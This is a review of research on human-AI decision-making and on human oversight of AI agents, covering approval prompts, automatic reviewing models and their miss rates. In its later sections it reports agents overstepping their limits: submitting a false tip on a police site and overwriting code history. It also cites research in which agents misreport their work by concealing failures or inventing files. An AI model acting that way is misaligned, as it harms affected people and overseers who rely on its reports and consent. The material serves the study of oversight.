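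Changing when the advice appears does not seem to be enough to improve accuracy. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, they saw the system's answer only if it contradicted the answer they had just given. In others, they saw it only on request. Neither made people significantly more accurate overall than showing the advice from the start. People who saw the advice only after a contradiction rejected more of it, both right and wrong.

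### Automate, assign or assist

When full automation is possible, a designer can let the model decide a case, give it to a person without help, or give it to a person along with the model's prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised January 2026) works out how to choose among these options and then tests that choice.

Their method needs one curve. The model estimates the probability $x$ that a statement is true, and $V(x)$ is the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing that estimate. If the model decides by itself, it is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The model should therefore decide when

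$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x)$$

In this framework, automation is worthwhile only because people use the model's estimate badly. If they made the best use of it, they would always do at least as well as the model, since they could copy the estimate.

To measure the curve, the researchers paid 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database built on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web, while the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in 2024), had no internet access. Overall, people who saw the model's estimates were right about as often as the model alone (73.5% versus 73.3%). They did much better than the model when it was unsure (62% versus 50%), but worse whenever its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

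A second experiment, with 80,000 judgements by new participants, compared five arrangements. The times in the table are averages over all statements, and those that the model decided count as zero.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, every statement | – | 73.3% | None |
| People, every statement | No estimate for the statement | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
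| People, every statement | One of three signals, like a traffic light | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People, every statement | The model's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Model when confident, people otherwise | No estimate for the statement | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Model when confident, people otherwise | The model's estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the statements between the model and people was the most accurate arrangement and took less than half as much human time as having people judge them all. Once the model had decided the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its estimates for the rest made no significant difference ($p$ = 0.44), since an uncertain estimate gives a person little useful information. Where people had to decide every case, as some laws require, seeing the estimates raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, and a three-way signal worked as well as an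 exact number.

The advantage over the model alone was statistically significant but small, at 1.6 percentage points. For 1,000 statements, that is 16 more correct answers for about five and a half hours of work, or 21 minutes per additional correct answer. Whether that is worth the time depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

The experiment also supports the warning about the 85% in the worked example. Agarwal and colleagues point out that earlier work on deferral assumed people's accuracy stays the same whatever they are told and whichever cases they receive. A forecast based on people's accuracy without estimates predicted that they would score 61% on the statements the model rated least likely to be true and 74% on those it rated most likely. With the traffic-light signal, they actually scored 73% and 78%.

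Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model's estimate was certain than when it was 50%, but this had only a modest effect on accuracy. Overconfidence was the larger problem. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave about the right weight to the model's estimates but far too much to their own impressions. This differs from In-Mind's suggestion that people underrate the machine, and implies that advertising a model's accuracy may do less good than showing people their own mistakes. The estimate relies on several assumptions about how people combine evidence, and the participants were members of the public checking trivia. Experienced radiologists may judge their own accuracy better.

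A stronger model would have high confidence on more statements, so fewer would fall into the middle range where people helped. The method still applies, but somebody has to measure the curve again for each new model.

### Calling a second person when the first disagrees

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure for organisations that cannot let a model decide anything alone. A person and a model judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. At least one person has therefore chosen every final answer.

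If a person is right with probability $p_H$ and the model with probability $p_M$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the tree is right with probability

$$p_H\,p_M + p_H^2\,(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)\,p_M\,p_H$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the model is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. If people are right 80% of the time and the model 85%, the tree is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote of three people. The tree uses 1.29 human judgements per case on average, and the vote uses 2.32 if it consults the third person only when the first two disagree.

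In theory, the tree is also six points more accurate than the model alone, but this did not happen with real data. Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing sets of human and machine judgements about skin cancer, faked videos, world events and whether offenders would be arrested again. In all six, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but the model alone was more accurate than the tree. The formula assumes that people and models make unrelated mistakes, but they tend to get the same cases wrong. When both make the same mistake, they agree, so nobody checks the case further.

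The tree is a better way to keep a person in every decision than the usual practice of showing that person the model's advice. In *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the same group compared the two on ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. The tree did better on all ten, by 4.45 points when pooled. The difference came from how each method settled disagreements:

| When person and model disagree | Person who sees the advice is right | Second person in the tree is right |
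|---|---|---|
| The model is right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| The model is wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who had formed a view mostly kept it, whether the model was right or wrong. This helped when the model was wrong, but the model was right more often. Per 1,000 cases, using a second person adds about 78 right answers in the first row and loses about 43 in the second. Kokje's face-matching experiment also used disagreement as the trigger, but it asked the same person to think again, whereas the tree sends the case to someone who has no earlier answer to defend.

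The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree used more labour. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advice method never did. The tree also depends on people being reasonably good at the task by themselves. On a set of hotel reviews where people could barely tell fake from real (51% right), some versions of advice with explanations did better than the tree.

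### The MASAI mammography trial

The best evidence on sorting cases in real work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. Images with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided every case.

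The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to one radiologist rather than two. That means roughly 110 readings per 100 women, compared with 200 under double reading, which fits the 44% reduction the trial measured.

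To show that the single readings were safe, doctors need to know how many cancers came to light between screening rounds, as well as whether screening found more cancers, because radiologists missed some of the cancers that appear between rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published this result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

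| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University ran the trial, and its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, describes the second row as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That difference could easily be chance ($p$ = 0.41). The trial was designed to test whether AI support increased interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly ruled that out, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Sweden can therefore nearly halve the reading without a large increase in missed cancers.

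The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some were probably dangerous tumours caught early, and others may have been slow-growing and would never have caused harm. The trial cannot separate the two, and as Sánchez points out, none of its analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

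MASAI also does not show how much of the benefit came from sorting and how much from the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. It did not test leaving low-risk images to the software alone. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing this. Software alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did in that trial (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

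### What a reviewer can still add

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still improve the result if the two make different mistakes. Sánchez writes that doctors settle too early on a first impression and get worse when they are tired, while models pick up misleading patterns from their training data, and their accuracy can decline unnoticed when the mix of patients changes. A doctor can also learn things that never reach the computer, such as that a patient would refuse surgery. On this account, a reviewer who has met the patient is more useful than one who looks at the same image as the model, even if the second is the better radiologist.

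Case-by-case review is poor at catching a gradual decline in a model's performance. Sánchez cites a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers found that it was bad at distinguishing patients with the condition from those without it, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Deferral makes such a decline even harder to notice, because nobody looks at the cases the model keeps. Having people judge a random sample of those cases would correct few errors, as the worked example shows, but the hospital could use the results to check whether the model's 98% figure still holds.

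The other reason to keep a reviewer is accountability. A patient can complain about a named doctor, and a medical board can discipline one, whereas responsibility for a model's mistake is spread among its developer, the hospital and the user. Accountability is a reason to accept some loss of accuracy, which a hospital can measure by scoring the model with and without its reviewers. But it justifies a smaller loss if the reviewer has 20 seconds per case and no information of their own, which is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone. The hospital could instead make a named doctor answerable for the referral threshold, the staffing and the random checks, all of which that doctor can control.

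## Human approval and monitoring of AI agents, since 2023

Deferral rules decide whether to send a single case, such as a mammogram or a loan application, to a person. From 2023, developers built language models into agents, programs that carry out a request through a series of actions, such as searching files, editing code, running commands and filling in web forms. Each action builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil many later steps. Agents also act faster than their users can read. Users face the same choice as supervisors of earlier automated systems: they can approve each step, which takes constant attention, or monitor the agent as it works, which people do badly.

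### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | When the user steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Throughout, because the user plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | At any time, by editing the plan or taking over a task |
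| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | When asked, or by sending comments |
| 4 | Approver | Decides nearly everything | To supply a password, clear an obstacle or approve a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Decides everything | Only to switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels of autonomy with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator chooses the sources and has the agent summarise them. A consultant tells the agent which parts of the literature to explore further. An approver supplies logins and confirms the format, and an observer receives the finished report. The model and its tools are the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that a more capable agent does not have to be more independent.

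Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe one decision, while these five describe a whole task. An agent with an approver makes most of its decisions at level 7 or higher on the older scale and a few at level 5. Approval therefore comes near the top of the new scale, although it is in the middle of the old one. The new scale also covers who draws up the plan, who may change it, and when the agent has to ask. But it does not specify how many actions need approval, so a product that requests approval twice a day and one that requests it two hundred times a day could both have an "approver".

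*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale for rating the risk of agents built in-house, so some companies may soon use it to sort their agents. But the vocabulary is not settled. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that names the machine's role, so its "consultant" is the AI rather than the user.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find the level, testers would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add human involvement until it reached a required success rate. This test partly measures ability, so an agent that never asks for anything but often fails would score as if it were designed to need a collaborator.

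### One coding task under three arrangements

Coding agents are the most widely used kind of AI agent, and Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is the one with the most published data. In a typical session, the user sends about four prompts and the agent takes around ten actions in response to each, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop an online shop from charging some customers twice. The agent takes 40 actions. In 22 of them it reads or searches files, which changes nothing. It also makes ten edits to the code, runs six tests on the developer's machine, and runs two commands that affect systems outside that machine.

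The agent makes two mistakes. In its third edit, it writes a rule that treats any two charges of the same amount on the same day as duplicates, although a customer may have bought two of the same item. Near the end, it runs a script to remove duplicate orders, but runs it on the live database instead of the test copy.

| Arrangement | Interruptions | Where the developer could catch the bad rule | Where the developer could catch the deletion |
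|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every edit and command | 18 | At the third prompt, before other code depends on it | At the seventeenth prompt, before it happens |
| Approve risky commands only | 2 | Nowhere, unless a test fails | At the first prompt, before it happens |
| Review everything at the end | 1 | In the finished code, with everything built on it | In the log, after the orders have gone |

Approving every action gives the developer the earliest chance to catch both mistakes, but only if they read the seventeenth prompt as carefully as the first. A developer running five such agents would get 90 prompts. Approving only risky commands works only if the software recognises that this script is risky. Reviewing at the end works well for the code, which the developer can still change, but badly for the database, which may need restoring from a backup.

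The developer can also approve the two risky outside commands while the agent works, then review the code after it finishes. This takes three interruptions and gives a reasonable chance of catching both mistakes.

### How people use approval

Claude Code originally asked before every edit and command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users changed this as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions increased too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one prompt.)

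Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring, which the drone experiments would class as a move from management by consent to management by exception. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more skeptical view, noting that these users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. About ten in eleven turns still run uninterrupted. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are steering the work, and may or may not notice a dangerous command.

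The agent stopped by itself more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. These stops help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. Waymo's cars have the same limitation when they request remote help.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

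### Justified trust and habit

People may approve 97% of commands because nearly all of them are safe, so that rate does not prove that they have stopped reading. Their trust is justified if they refuse dangerous commands more often than safe ones. If they approve both at about the same rate, they are approving out of habit.

Some evidence is consistent with justified trust in agents. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People who know their subject also delegate more. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions, each expert prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for each novice prompt. At least 28% of sessions at intermediate level or above ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with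 15% of novices' sessions. Claude rated expertise and success from the transcripts, so these figures are approximate.

The best evidence that people approve prompts out of habit comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. An outside company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, in which they worked with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

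The dangerous commands were no safer late in a session, so justified trust cannot explain the fall, which resembles the complacency seen in the 1990s experiments. Some of the fall may have another cause, since testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Testers might also have been more careful with their own code, where a wrong approval could have harmed them. But even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up, five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so reducing the number of prompts is unlikely to be enough.

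People are more critical of larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This may be partly because rejecting a plan is an easy way to revise it, but it shows that people read plans and have opinions about them.

### Studies of people who oversee AI at work

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or to focus on borderline cases.

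In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, the same group (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) then followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant by reviewing its conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students and each other, and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

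The researchers then changed the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and tutors liked a feature for sharing cases with colleagues. But the tutors were still unsure whether their comments mattered. Their doubt was reasonable, because the course used the comments to update the assistant only once, and a better interface could not have fixed that. The study involved only eight tutors and an assistant that only answered questions, but anyone who reviews an agent's logs after the fact may have the same experience.

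Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers who oversee coding agents and found that they took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the online shop, the agent could write the bad rule and then a test that the rule passes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite these interviews to argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to do their own job while judging a fast, dense stream of actions. Repeated prompts wear down their attention, and as the agent does more of the work, they lose the skills they would need to judge it. Bainbridge made much the same argument about process plants. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is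 easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce confident, simplified plans that discourage scrutiny.

Some steps of this argument have better support than others. The experiment with 1,053 testers fits the claim about attention. The claim about lost skill relies mostly on workers' own accounts and on studies of people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays. This evidence doesn't show how much a developer's judgement declines after a year of supervising agents. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and give no example of it happening.

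They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Experienced Claude Code users have adapted by approving less and interrupting more, but nobody has yet tested whether they catch more dangerous actions this way.

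### The false tip in Philadelphia

When an agent acts without human approval, people have to find its mistakes afterwards. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

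The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

The harm was small because the site's spam filter stopped the tip, not because of Anthropic's monitoring. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective. Anthropic may have kept records of the session, but nobody used them to warn the police while the tip was fresh. Reviewing a random sample of sessions would probably not have helped, because small samples usually miss rare errors, as with the weekly checks in Utah's prescribing pilot. To find a single serious mistake, reviewers have to search for consequential actions, such as every form the agent has sent to a government site.

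Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Human approval beforehand would have suited form submissions better than review afterward, because the agent could not take back a submitted form.

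### What the evidence supports for each remedy

Developers can sort actions by risk, so that people approve fewer of them and have more reason to read each request. Claude Code lets its agent read files and edit code inside the project without asking, and applies a check to almost everything else. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a meaningful unit of work before the user reviews all the changes together. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people judge larger units more critically, but this evidence is indirect. A direct trial would have to plant errors in both batches and single prompts and compare how many errors people caught in each.

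There is little experimental evidence for making actions reversible, but a mistake that a developer can undo does less harm if it gets past approval, provided someone notices it in time. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents using its models and estimates that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 40 actions per session, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would mean about one approval every three sessions. However, Claude itself judged whether each action was reversible, and that often depends on the situation. For example, a deleted file can be restored if a copy exists.

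Summaries are the least promising remedy when the agent writes them itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or invented files, and recommend checking summaries against the raw record of actions. Anthropic similarly found that a reviewing model became worse at identifying actions users had not authorised when it could read the agent's explanations and the results of its actions. Anthropic therefore shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

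That reviewing model has the strongest measured results. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The two kinds of reviewer can also be compared case by case:

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and the model to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed.

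The model performed worse on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the model had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the code's history.

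The system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but if one action in a thousand were dangerous, these false alarms would still outnumber correct blocks by about five to one. The system reports each block to the agent instead of a person. The agent usually looks for another way to do the job, so a false alarm leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user.

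Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the model as reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic sells the product and ran or paid for most of these tests. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the competing coding company Cursor, also argue that people stop reading approval prompts after enough of them, and they describe their own automatic reviewer.

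In August 2026 Anthropic made the reviewing model the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The case against reducing autonomy

For most actions, the evidence is against making agents less independent to compensate for poor human oversight. Moving an agent from level 4 to level 1 on Feng's scale, or requiring approval of every command, gives people more of the task at which the testers failed. It also encourages them to avoid the task, so a strict rule can leave an agent with less supervision than a moderate one. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted automatic review because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks altogether.

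Anthropic uses its usage data to argue that regulators should not require approval of every action, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act already takes a similar approach, requiring effective oversight without prescribing a particular pattern. Proving that oversight is effective is harder. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) advises readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would provide some evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, but warn that employers could misuse the results to rate their staff.

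Giving an agent less autonomy still makes sense for some work. A developer who is learning a new language benefits from writing the code, and a command that could destroy a company's records deserves a person's full attention, which is easier to give when there are few other requests to approve.

For other dangerous actions, a designer can limit what the agent can do instead of making it ask for approval more often. Feng and colleagues call what an agent can do its agency, and how independently it works its autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little harm. If the shop's agent had had access only to the test copy of the database, it could have worked just as independently, and its script would have deleted no real orders even if nobody had read the seventeenth prompt.
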